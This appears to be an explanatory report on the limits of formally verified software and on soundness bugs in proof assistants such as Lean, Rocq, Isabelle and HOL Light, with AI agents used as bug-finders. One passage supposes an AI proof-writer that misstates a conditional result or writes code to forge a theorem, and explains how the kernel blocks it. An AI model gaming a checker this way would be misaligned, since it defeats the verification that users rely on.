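However, a "defect" here means a departure from the specification, so the count leaves out mistakes in the specification itself. The seL4 developers therefore also run tests to check that the kernel does what they intended.

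### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

| Assumption | Why the proof depends on it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on Arm) | They control entry to and exit from the kernel, and some of the hardware |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a valid state |
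| The hardware works as the model describes | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change memory |
| The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly | The proof treats them as having no effect on the kernel's behaviour |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor |
| The team identified every condition for safe use of virtual memory | Isabelle checks the conditions but not that the list is complete |
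| Isabelle checked the proof correctly | A prover that accepts a false statement could hide a defect |

The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, through which a program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long an operation takes.

The foundation considers the assumption about Isabelle the least worrying and advises anyone with doubts to look at the other assumptions first. The defects found so far support that advice.

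In March 2026, seL4's proofs had two gaps that matter for vehicles in particular. They covered seL4 only on a single processor core, and they did not cover the version that guarantees each task a share of processor time. That guarantee would let a brake controller meet its deadlines even when another program is busy. Heiser expected the proof of the version with this guarantee in 2027.

### Where seL4 runs

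The Chinese carmaker NIO uses seL4 in production cars, starting with the ONVO L60, which went into mass production in September 2024. NIO has put its SkyOS software into more than 600,000 vehicles, but that number covers a family of operating systems, only part of which uses seL4.

Most public examples in aircraft are demonstrations. In a project funded by DARPA, the American military research agency, engineers put seL4 into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and gave professional hackers full access to its camera system during a flight. The hackers could crash the virtual machine that ran the camera, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* reports that they could not affect the flight. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to take over a small drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since tested avionics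 software on seL4 in a simulated laboratory and with real hardware attached. Air-traffic controllers use a commercial voice system that runs on seL4.

The hacking tests are good evidence that seL4 isolates programs as intended. But isolation only stops a fault in one program from affecting others, so a brake controller that calculates the wrong force will still do so on seL4.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

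CompCert and seL4 had been in development for years when these results were obtained. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and exchange messages to keep them consistent. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are easy to get wrong because messages can arrive late or twice and servers can crash at any moment.

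Fonseca and colleagues read the verified systems' code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users.

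"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across Chapar, Verdi and IronFleet, none of them in the systems' protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Chapar's protocol assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but its shim layer used one that can do both, so clients could receive out-of-date values. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs.

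One of the eleven was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each entry that a lagging server had missed, so after about 500,000 missed entries it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function was correct assuming unlimited memory, just as the brake controller in the first section was correct assuming integers of unlimited size.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the altered program still passed verification. Without that guarantee, a bank transfer could be paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. In Chapar, an example program checked a condition that was always true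 at that point, so the check could never fail.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that line could still show no errors, and the crash was mentioned on a later line. The build program then accepted any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. The second bug, a package of incompatible files, made the prover crash and so triggered the first. The third made the verifier report success if the user interrupted it.

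None of these three bugs involved faulty reasoning by a prover. But Fonseca and colleagues excluded the verifier's core, the operating system and the hardware from their study, so their results can't show how common bugs are in those parts.

### A verified compression library

A more recent test, of the file compression library lean-zip, used far more computing effort. Ten AI agents wrote the library and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it is useful only alongside lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the compression method itself.

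In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) had Claude, an AI model, look for security holes in the code. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Sixteen fuzzers ran 105,823,818 tests over about 19 hours and found two faults.

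The first was a missing specification. No theorems had been proved about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tries to set aside that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. The header of a 156-byte archive can give a size of several exabytes, which makes the program run out of memory and crash.

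The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24, computing the sum with unsigned 64-bit integers. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest such integer, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever is next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

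Gopinathan found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, largely because the Lean language prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems. Fuzzing of this kind mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so it was a weaker test of whether lean-zip compresses correctly. Still, more than 100 million fuzzing attempts found faults only in code that had no proof.

### Wrong specifications

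Fuzzing is poor at finding wrong specifications, because a program that meets a wrong specification may never crash. Somebody has to find such errors by comparing the specification with what people wanted.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) looked for faulty exercises in CLEVER, a set of 161 exercises that test whether AI systems can write verified programs in Lean. Each exercise has an English description and a formal specification written by a person. The AI system must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the human one, and write a program and prove it correct. Sosso and colleagues gave the exercises to three AI agents and asked them to report any that seemed impossible or wrong.

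In the CLEVER benchmark, 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were judged arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions. An earlier automated test had flagged only 18 problems.

The best agent wrote acceptable specifications for up to 98.8% of the exercises, but that figure is based mostly on the agents' own judgment. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that people write wrong specifications than that AI systems write right ones. The exercises are also short and had received much less scrutiny than seL4's specification, so the error rate of one half should not be applied to a certified product.

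*Vero* (2026), which tests AI agents on 43 verified software projects, has a similar result for larger programs. The researchers asked agents to prove that a specification was false for the project's own reference program, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicted another specification. They confirmed 38 faulty specifications, in 9 of the 43 projects. Seven of the faulty specifications were in one library and omitted a condition on the permitted inputs. Claude found 33 of the 38, and another agent, Codex, found 30.

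The errors in *Vero* made specifications too strict. An engineer would probably notice such an error, because the proof would fail. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's specifications tended to be too loose, which is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. The first specification of the brake clamp was also too loose, since a function that never brakes would have satisfied it.

When a proof fails, a company with a release date to meet may be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof goes through, instead of fixing the program. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code, because weakening one can look like ordinary engineering judgment.

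Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified code nevertheless has so few bugs because a bug survives only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the prover, hides it. This is unlikely if the two mistakes are independent, but much more likely if one misunderstanding causes both. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that a sensor can never report a negative speed may write that belief into both the program and the specification.

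One way to look for loose specifications is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that made such changes at random, and it rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 attempts for one function and about 8,000 for another. Another way is to prove that the specification has a desirable property, as the seL4 team did for security. Neither method can show that a specification is complete, because what people want from a program exists only informally until somebody writes it down.

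### Which causes are common

The studies of CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip found 26 faults in total, leaving aside a few crashes of the CompCert compiler itself. They divide by cause as follows:

| Cause | CompCert | Distributed systems | lean-zip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code, including runtimes | 6 | 10 | 1 | 17 |
| Wrong model of the machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
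| Wrong or missing specification | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verification tools, outside the prover's core | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hardware | 0 | not studied | 0 | 0 |
| Prover's core | 0 | not studied | 0 | 0 |

Some of these faults could go in another row. The archive reader in lean-zip, for example, was also unverified code. But under any reasonable classification, most of the faults were in unverified code next to the proved part. Ordinary compilers also belong in this group, although none of the 26 faults came from one. Yang and colleagues found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, so a proof about C code needs either a verified compiler or a check of the compiled program.

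The table probably understates the number of wrong specifications, because most of these studies looked for crashes and wrong outputs. When researchers examined specifications directly, they found errors in half of CLEVER's exercises and a fifth of *Vero*'s projects. Specifications that many people have used and tested for years are probably better, but no one has audited enough of them to say by how much.

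The zero for hardware is also weak evidence, since none of the studies set out to test it and the seL4 developers did find some wrong assumptions about hardware. The zero for provers is slightly stronger evidence, because a soundness bug that let through a false theorem about CompCert's optimisations or seL4's code could have caused a defect in the verified code. Six years of processor time on CompCert and more than 15 years of seL4 use have not revealed such a defect.

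## Why does every proof depend on one small program?

The seL4 proofs have more than a million lines, and AI systems now write much longer ones. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate. Nobody is going to read all of it, so the main reason to believe it is that Lean's kernel accepted it, and the kernel is short enough for people to read.

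A proof assistant as a whole is a large program with a parser, a library, many search procedures and links to outside tools, and any of that code can have bugs. Two designs, both about half a century old, keep such bugs from producing false theorems.

### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972. Users could not easily add their own proof commands, and storing every step of every proof used up the memory. Paulson notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that the laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared it.

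At Edinburgh, Milner solved both problems. The new version carried out each step of a proof but kept only the resulting theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room for the next part of a proof. Because the system discarded the proof, it needed another way to guarantee that each theorem had been proved. Milner therefore made "theorem" an abstract data type, meaning that only a few designated functions can create one. These functions are the rules of logic, and together they form the kernel. Other code can read a theorem, store it or pass it to a rule, but cannot make one. Milner designed a programming language, ML, whose type checker enforces this restriction.

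HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has ten basic rules. A theorem in HOL Light consists of some assumptions and a conclusion, separated by the symbol ⊢. Two of the rules are enough for a short proof:

- ASSUME takes any statement p and returns {p} ⊢ p. In words, p follows if one assumes p.
- EQ_MP takes two theorems. If one concludes that p = q and the other concludes p, it returns a theorem that concludes q, with the assumptions of both. Otherwise it fails. Between statements, "=" means that both are true or both are false.

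Suppose a proof about the brake clamp needs to turn "x > max" into "max < x". The kernel can do it in three steps:

| Step | Call to the kernel | Theorem returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASSUME "(x > max) = (max < x)" | {(x > max) = (max < x)} ⊢ (x > max) = (max < x) |
| 2 | ASSUME "x > max" | {x > max} ⊢ x > max |
| 3 | EQ_MP on the results of steps 1 and 2 | {(x > max) = (max < x), x > max} ⊢ max < x |

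In a real proof, a library theorem would take the place of step 1, and its assumption would disappear from the result.

People usually call these rules through tactics, which are programs that search for a proof. Suppose a bug makes a tactic use "x ≥ max" in step 2. That step still succeeds, because a proof may assume anything. In step 3, the kernel stops with an error because "x ≥ max" doesn't match the left side of the equation, "x > max", so the tactic produces no theorem.

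An AI system that writes proofs might also present "max < x" as true in all cases after assuming x > max. But the theorem from step 3 still lists that assumption, and the rules allow a proof to remove it only by moving it into the conclusion, which then becomes "if x > max, then max < x". Or the AI might skip the proof and write code that creates the theorem "⊢ max < x" directly, but the ML type checker would reject that code before it ran.

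The kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from the rules, but not that it is the theorem the user meant to prove. A faulty tactic could prove a different statement, perhaps one with an extra assumption, so the proof assistant also has to compare the result with the original goal.

### Proofs written out in full

The other design is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The proof assistant writes out the complete proof as data, called a proof object, and a simple program checks it. The proof object may take up many megabytes, but every step in it follows one of a small number of rules. A sceptic can therefore write a new checker and needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

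Rocq and Lean work this way. In their logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The three-step derivation becomes one line of Lean:

```
theorem step (p q : Prop) (h : p = q) (hp : p) : q := Eq.mp h hp
```

The proof object is the part after `:=`, and the kernel checks it much as a compiler checks types. The term `h` is a proof of p = q, so `Eq.mp h` turns a proof of p into a proof of q. Since `hp` is a proof of p, the whole expression is a proof of q, which matches the statement. If a faulty tactic had written `Eq.mp h h`, the kernel would have rejected the theorem because the second `h` is a proof of p = q, not of p.

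Lean's elaborator turns a user's text into such expressions. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes it as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The elaborator often catches mistakes, but the kernel has to reject every bad proof without its help.

Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, prefers Milner's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he likens storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down. He adds that he knows of no independent checker that has caught an error a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such errors in Lean's kernel. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found them, and a separately written checker, nanoda, caught them all.

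Proof objects also help against deliberate cheating. In either design, tactics normally run in the same process as the kernel. A careless tactic cannot bypass the kernel, but a hostile one might alter the computer's memory directly. The notes to Lean (2026) version 4.32.1 acknowledge that such a program has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. With a proof object, a user can avoid this problem by exporting the proof and checking it in a fresh process that runs none of the proof author's code.

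A prover can also combine the designs. One version of HOL Light records its proofs and exports them for other programs to check. As a further safeguard, Paulson recommends writing proofs that people can read. A reader who follows the argument may notice a wrong definition, which a kernel can't detect.

### How small is small?

HOL Light's kernel is a single file of about 500 lines, according to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Paulson's article. Lean's official kernel fills a directory of C++ files. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is a better guide to how much code Lean's logic needs, and it has just under 5,000 lines, about ten times as many as HOL Light's kernel. Rocq's kernel is larger still. Among other things, it has to check that recursive functions terminate.

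Most of the difference comes from what is built into each kernel. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL (the usual form of Isabelle) use higher-order logic, which starts from a few basic rules. Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which types can depend on values, so "list of length n" is a type. Their kernels have built-in rules for defining new kinds of data and for recursion.

Suppose an engineer wants to define the even numbers by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. In higher-order logic, a program outside the kernel can turn this into an ordinary definition. It considers every set that contains 0 and that, whenever it contains n, also contains n + 2. A number is even if it belongs to all of these sets. The program then uses the kernel's ordinary rules to prove three facts:

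1. Zero is even, because it belongs to every such set.
2. If n is even, then n belongs to every such set. So does n + 2, which is therefore even.
3. If a property holds for 0 and carries over from n to n + 2, it holds for every even number, because the numbers with that property form one of these sets.

Fact 3 is the induction principle for even numbers. In Lean, the user declares the two rules, and the kernel generates the induction principle and accepts it without proof. Some declarations are harmful, so the kernel must check each one.

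For example, a programmer might declare a statement B with one rule: B holds if B implies False. If B holds, only that rule could have established it, so B implies False, and False follows. This shows that B implies False without assuming that B holds. By the rule, B therefore holds, and False follows without any assumption. Lean's kernel rejects the declaration because B appears as the premise of an implication inside its own rule. If the kernel's programmers had forgotten this check, it would accept a contradiction.

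In higher-order logic, forgetting the check would not cause this harm. The program that handles definitions would have to prove the same facts about B from the ordinary rules, and the kernel would never accept all of them because they contradict one another.

### Theft and honest toil

Paulson takes his case for a small kernel from Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Deriving recursive functions from basic logic is slow work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks, but the code for it stays outside the kernel, where its mistakes can't lead to contradictions. He notes that several soundness bugs in Rocq involved built-in recursive functions, and that Lean's bug of July 2026 was in its built-in treatment of nested types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. He advises anyone whose main concern is soundness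 to use HOL Light or HOL4, and adds that his own system, Isabelle, has had more bugs than either.

Even in higher-order logic, a bad definition can introduce a contradiction. If a user could define a number c as c = c + 1, then 0 = 1 would follow. The HOL kernels therefore accept a definition only if it meets certain conditions. Gordon reports that the first version of these conditions looked obviously correct, but two people independently noticed that it was wrong.

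One argument for a larger kernel is speed. Wang (2024), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking*, tested this by extending the kernel of HOL Light. HOL Light's only built-in logical symbol is equality, and it defines even "and" and "implies" in terms of it. Wang built a version in which "implies" and "for all" were also basic. Deriving "A and B" from A and B then took 31 recorded steps instead of 55, and the corresponding rule for "or" took 21 instead of 156. Across the standard library, the compressed proof files shrank to 64% of their former size, and an outside checker needed 38% less time. The experiment added only two symbols, so it can't show how much Lean and Rocq gain from building in much more.

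Another advantage of a larger kernel is that it can do calculations. The kernels of Lean and Rocq can run a function and use the answer. HOL Light's kernel can do almost no calculation, so a proof that depends on a long one has to justify every step with the basic rules. Some users also want proofs that contain programs they can execute. But that alone doesn't require a large kernel, since Isabelle generated the executable safe-distance checker described earlier from a proof in higher-order logic.

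Uniformity also helps keep the kernel small. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that Lean's whole library rests on a hierarchy of types, function types, and one general scheme for declaring new types. This scheme replaces many separate constructions, and Lean uses it to keep other things out of the kernel. For instance, Lean's *Inductive Types* explains that Lean translates recursive functions into the recursion principles that come with each type, so the kernel needs no separate check that they terminate.

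Paulson was not sure why dependent type theories don't derive their data types from something simpler, and guessed that the reason was technical. Lean users had asked the same question. In 2022, Johnson reported in *Inductive constructions* rebuilding all the types in Lean's core library from three basic ones. In August 2026, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, announced a tool that can use five basic types to construct any type Lean's scheme allows, with proofs that the construction obeys the expected rules (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner, 2026).

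Much of the built-in machinery is therefore not logically necessary. But it is convenient, because Lean's kernel applies the built-in rules automatically when it calculates, whereas the rules that Breitner's tool proves are ordinary theorems, which a proof has to cite each time. Lean's developers have so far kept the general scheme and are simplifying the code around it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says they are also working on simpler kernels.

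Paulson has the better argument on soundness, because a check that isn't in the kernel can't fail there. The argument for larger kernels is convenience and speed, which matter to a team that has to finish a proof.

### From one contradiction to everything

In both designs, if the kernel has a soundness bug, no other part of the assistant is designed to stop a false theorem, and one false theorem is enough to prove any other.

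HOL Light defines False as the statement that every statement is true, written ∀p. p. If the kernel ever accepts False, two lines prove whatever one likes:

1. ⊢ ∀p. p (this is False, by definition)
2. ⊢ the brakes always work (from line 1, with "the brakes always work" in place of p)

The same two lines prove that the brakes never work. In Lean, False is a statement with no rules for proving it. A proof by cases needs one argument for each rule, so a proof by cases on False needs no arguments, and again any statement follows.

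The bug can allow a proof of False without involving False directly. If it lets the kernel accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, a user can combine that with the ordinary proof that 2 + 2 is not 5 to prove False. This is why the release notes for the July bug in Lean (2026) version 4.32.2 say that the kernel could accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

Such a bug raises doubts about every theorem the kernel has accepted. Users can't tell from the success message which proofs relied on the bug, and later proofs build on earlier ones. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has nearly 300,000 theorems, by Hales's count. If a basic one were false, thousands of others could depend on it, even if each was correctly derived.

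Discovering the bug takes away a reason for believing those theorems, but the bug doesn't make them false. A proof that never reached the faulty code is as good as it was before. People can usually restore the lost reason by repairing the kernel and rechecking all the old proofs. Any proof that passes did not depend on that bug. One of the newest Lean checkers can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura. If a proof fails, its theorem may still be true, but somebody has to find another proof. For a product like the SAMS braking software, the manufacturer could not rely on the old result until the proof had passed again.

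Rerunning the proofs would not help if the logic itself were inconsistent, because even a kernel with no bugs would then accept contradictions. An inconsistent logic is much less likely than a programming mistake. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms, so a contradiction in that version would also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. De Moura classed the July bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic.

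### Bugs outside the kernel

A bug in a tactic, a search procedure or an AI system normally does much less harm. The proof fails or takes too long, and somebody has to try again. This is why developers can add experimental tools to a proof assistant without putting its existing theorems at risk, and why it matters little whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Some code outside the kernel matters too, because it affects what a theorem means. A bug in the code that displays formulas could show the user a different statement from the one the kernel accepted. The SAMS project's translator from C into Isabelle's logic is another example.

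Users can also choose to trust more code. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by compiling and running a program, then adds the answer as an axiom. This is much faster than calculating inside the kernel, but it makes the compiler part of the trusted base. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel to "prove" the theorem this way. Anyone who receives a Lean proof can check for this shortcut with `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the proof uses. For the fake proof, the list included the axiom that `native_decide` had added.

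## Which prover bugs have been found, and how did they let false statements through?

In a December 2016 message that Kubota quotes, Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, warned users against assuming that any prover of Milner's kind was completely correct, which he said "was never the case in last decades". LCF, HOL88, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have all accepted a contradiction at some time.

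In most of these bugs, a rule of logic was valid only under some condition, and the prover failed to check that condition in an unusual case.

### Definitions

A definition should only give a new name to something that already exists. If a prover accepted the definition c = not c, a contradiction would follow in two lines:

1. If c is true, the definition makes it false.
2. If c is false, the definition makes it true.

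A prover can reject this by allowing only older names on the right-hand side. Isabelle can't use such a simple rule because it supports overloading, which gives one name separate definitions for separate types. For example, "≤" means one thing for numbers and another for sets. The name exists before any of its definitions, and users can add more definitions later. A circle can therefore run through several definitions that each look harmless alone. One might make c for numbers equal to c for sets, and another might make c for sets the opposite of c for numbers.

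In 2005, Isabelle accepted some circular definitions. Its developers then added a check that follows each chain of definitions and rejects any that leads back to its start.

That check followed names but not types. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found a circular definition that went through a type. They defined a type whose elements are True and c, and defined c as the statement that this type has more than one element. If c is true, the two elements are the same and the type has only one, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two elements, so c is true. The contradiction took only a few lines of ordinary Isabelle text. Isabelle's check now follows types as well.

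The gap was probably already there when TÜV accepted Isabelle for the SAMS braking software. Nothing suggests that the SAMS proofs relied on it, but the gap shows how long a serious fault can remain in a prover with many expert users.

HOL88, an early version of the HOL system, had a different problem with definitions. It accepted some whose right-hand side contained an unbound variable, one that could stand for anything. If c is defined by c = n, where n can be any number, then c = 0 and c = 1, so 0 = 1.

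The same thing can happen less visibly with a variable that stands for a type. The statement "there are two different things of type α" is true if α is the type of numbers and false if α is a type with one element. If c is defined as a name for this statement, c is both true and false. A HOL kernel therefore has to check that every type variable on the right-hand side of a definition also appears in the type of the new constant.

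Almost 40 years later, Patrick Hulin found a related omission in Lean with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof under construction contains temporary variables for things assumed along the way, and none may remain in the finished result. Lean's kernel checked this for definitions and theorems, but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents later proofs can't inspect. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug.

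### Deciding whether two terms are the same

The rule EQ_MP from the previous section applies only if one term matches another, so a kernel constantly has to decide whether two terms are the same. Names of bound variables should make no difference, so λx.x and λy.y are the same function, which returns its input. But λy.x is a different function, which ignores its input y and always returns x.

Paulson once introduced a bug into LCF by speeding up the check for whether two terms are equal. His change skipped the piece-by-piece comparison when both terms occupied the same place in the computer's memory. This is correct for complete terms but not for the bodies of functions. When the program compared λx.x with λy.x, both bodies were the same x in memory, so it treated the functions as equal, even though x is the input in the first function and some fixed value from outside in the second.

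The first function returns 5 when applied to 5, and the second returns x, so 5 = x. Applying both to 6 gives 6 = x, and therefore 5 = 6, a contradiction. The prover did not check whether the two occurrences of x had the same role.

Replacing a variable with another term causes similar trouble. For every number x, there is a number y that differs from x. If a program replaces x with y without checking whether the name y is already in use, the result is the false statement that some number y differs from itself. A correct program first renames the inner y. In an Isabelle mailing list thread that also includes Schmalz, a contributor wrote that most, and perhaps all, HOL systems had at some stage had problems with operations like this one.

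Lean's comparison is harder because its kernel must also treat terms as equal if they evaluate to the same result. Its test never accepts an unequal pair, but it sometimes fails to accept an equal one. For example, it might accept a = b and b = c but not a = c.

To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons by grouping the terms, and it treated any two terms in a group as equal. Once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it would accept a = c, although it would have rejected that equation before those comparisons. Its answer therefore depended on the order of the comparisons.

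The later answer is correct, since a does equal c, but the change in answers can still cause an error. When a user declares a new type, the kernel generates a recursion principle with two parts that must agree, a type and a rule for calculating. According to the release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.34.0, a crafted input used the changing answers to make the two parts disagree, which led to a proof of False. Version 4.34.0 stores each pair separately, so the result of a comparison no longer depends on earlier ones.

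Some bugs came from name clashes. One of Rocq's evaluators translates Rocq names into valid OCaml names. In Rocq 8.5, it translated the Greek letter α and the name `__U03b1_` into the same OCaml name, so a user could make it confuse True with False. Lean had a similar bug in 2026. Its kernel creates auxiliary types with `_nested` in their names, and a user could declare something with a clashing name. Lean 4.33.0 rejects such names.

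### Shortcuts around the kernel

For long calculations, most proof assistants offer a faster alternative to the kernel, such as Lean's `native_decide`, but it adds a compiler or evaluator to the trusted base.

Isabelle's "normalisation by evaluation" method translates a statement into a program, runs the program and translates the result back, without deriving each step from the basic rules. In 2025, Isabelle's developers corrected a fault that could make the method confirm false statements. The method had not fully handled polymorphism, which lets code work for many types at once. Isabelle marks theorems that depend on a shortcut of this kind, so users can check whether theirs do.

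Lean's shortcut didn't always appear in the list of axioms a proof relied on. In October 2023, *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) described a function that reads a random byte and returns true or false depending on its value. Lean's logic treats a function without inputs as a fixed value, but a compiled program can return a different result each time it runs. Carneiro ran the function twice in one proof, to show that the value was both false and true. This proved a contradiction about one time in four, when both runs gave the required result, and Lean's list of axioms for it was empty. He suggested turning the shortcut into an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

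Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used the same kind of disagreement between logic and compiled code. Lean's logical definition returns an empty text when a program requests a one-byte piece of a text at an enormously high position, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had this bug. Lean's developers fixed the unsafe memory access in about three hours and the remaining disagreement in five days.

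Rocq builds two fast evaluators into its kernel, so a theorem that depends on them carries no special mark. One translates terms into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual machine. The other, the native evaluator, translates them into OCaml and compiles them. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. The list as of version 8.20, in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, contains 49 fixed bugs. Nineteen were in the evaluators, and 17 of those affected at least one of the two fast ones.

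The missing checks were often simple:

- If a type had more than 256 alternatives, the bytecode evaluator confused some of them with one another. Two different values could then count as equal.
- The native evaluator compared the wrong parts of certain types in every version from 8.5 to 8.16.0.
- On 32-bit computers, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 multiplied long integers incorrectly. Any calculation with Rocq's library for very large numbers was therefore wrong.
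- An evaluator could change an array in the course of a calculation, and the kernel then compared the changed version instead of the original.

Rocq also comes with coqchk, a separate program that rechecks compiled files without the fast evaluators. According to the list, at least 23 of the 49 bugs never affected coqchk.

PVS, a prover from SRI International that NASA has used for air-traffic software, relies much more heavily on fast procedures. It has no small kernel like HOL Light's, and its automated procedures for arithmetic and logic are the ordinary way to prove things. These procedures are part of the trusted base, so a bug in any of them can let a false theorem through. Users have reported soundness bugs in PVS since the 1990s.

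### Rocq's termination and module checks

The remaining bugs on Rocq's list are mostly in the rules that decide which terms are allowed:

| Part of Rocq | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 |
| Library axioms that conflict with the logic or the evaluators | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Built-in access to the fields of a record | 3 |
| Other | 3 |
| **Total** | **49** |

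Five of the 49, spread over several rows, concern the check that recursive functions terminate. In Rocq, a function that never terminates can be used to prove anything. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) illustrates this with a function called boom, which takes a number, is supposed to return a proof of False, and is defined as boom(n) = boom(n). The types are correct because the inner call also has the type of a proof of False. The function never produces such a proof, but without a termination check Rocq would accept the definition, and it could then be used to prove False.

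Rocq therefore allows a recursive call only on a part of the original input, such as n − 1 when the input is n. This is easy to check for a simple function but much harder if functions call one another, pass themselves as arguments or contain further recursive functions. The check dates from the 1990s, and several people have extended it since. It never had an exact specification, so nobody could prove it correct.

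Rocq 9.1.0, released on 15 September 2025, fixed four more faults in this check (Rocq Prover, 2025). According to the Rocq Prover changelog, in one, the check examined only some of a function's arguments for forbidden recursive calls. Another arose from nested case distinctions, and a third from simplifying a term incorrectly before checking it. The fourth caused a contradiction only for users who also assumed propositional extensionality, a common axiom under which two statements are equal if each implies the other.

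An advisory from the security company VulnCheck describes another bug, which remained until version 9.2.0 in March 2026. A recursive function could pass itself to a second function, which then called it on an input that was not smaller. The check looked inside the second function and found the bad call if that function was an ordinary definition, but not if it was itself recursive. This allowed the construction of a type equal to its own negation, which is the definition c = not c in another form. The construction required no axioms, unsafe settings or additional programs, and Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions showed nothing unusual.

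Version 9.2.0 also fixed a related oversight in how the check handles a recursive function that contains others. The check treats some inputs as fixed if they are the same in every call, but it had examined only the calls that each inner function made to itself. According to another VulnCheck advisory, two functions that called each other could therefore change such an input, even making it grow, without being detected. Tristan Stérin, who used AI to search for prover bugs, shares credit for both discoveries with Jonathan Brossard.

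Another fault remained in 9.2.0. The termination check uses a record of which parts of a value count as smaller, and a proof that two types are equal can change that record. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, the bug arises because the check doesn't examine the record again after such a change. Including the five on the older list, at least 12 faults have been found in Rocq's termination check.

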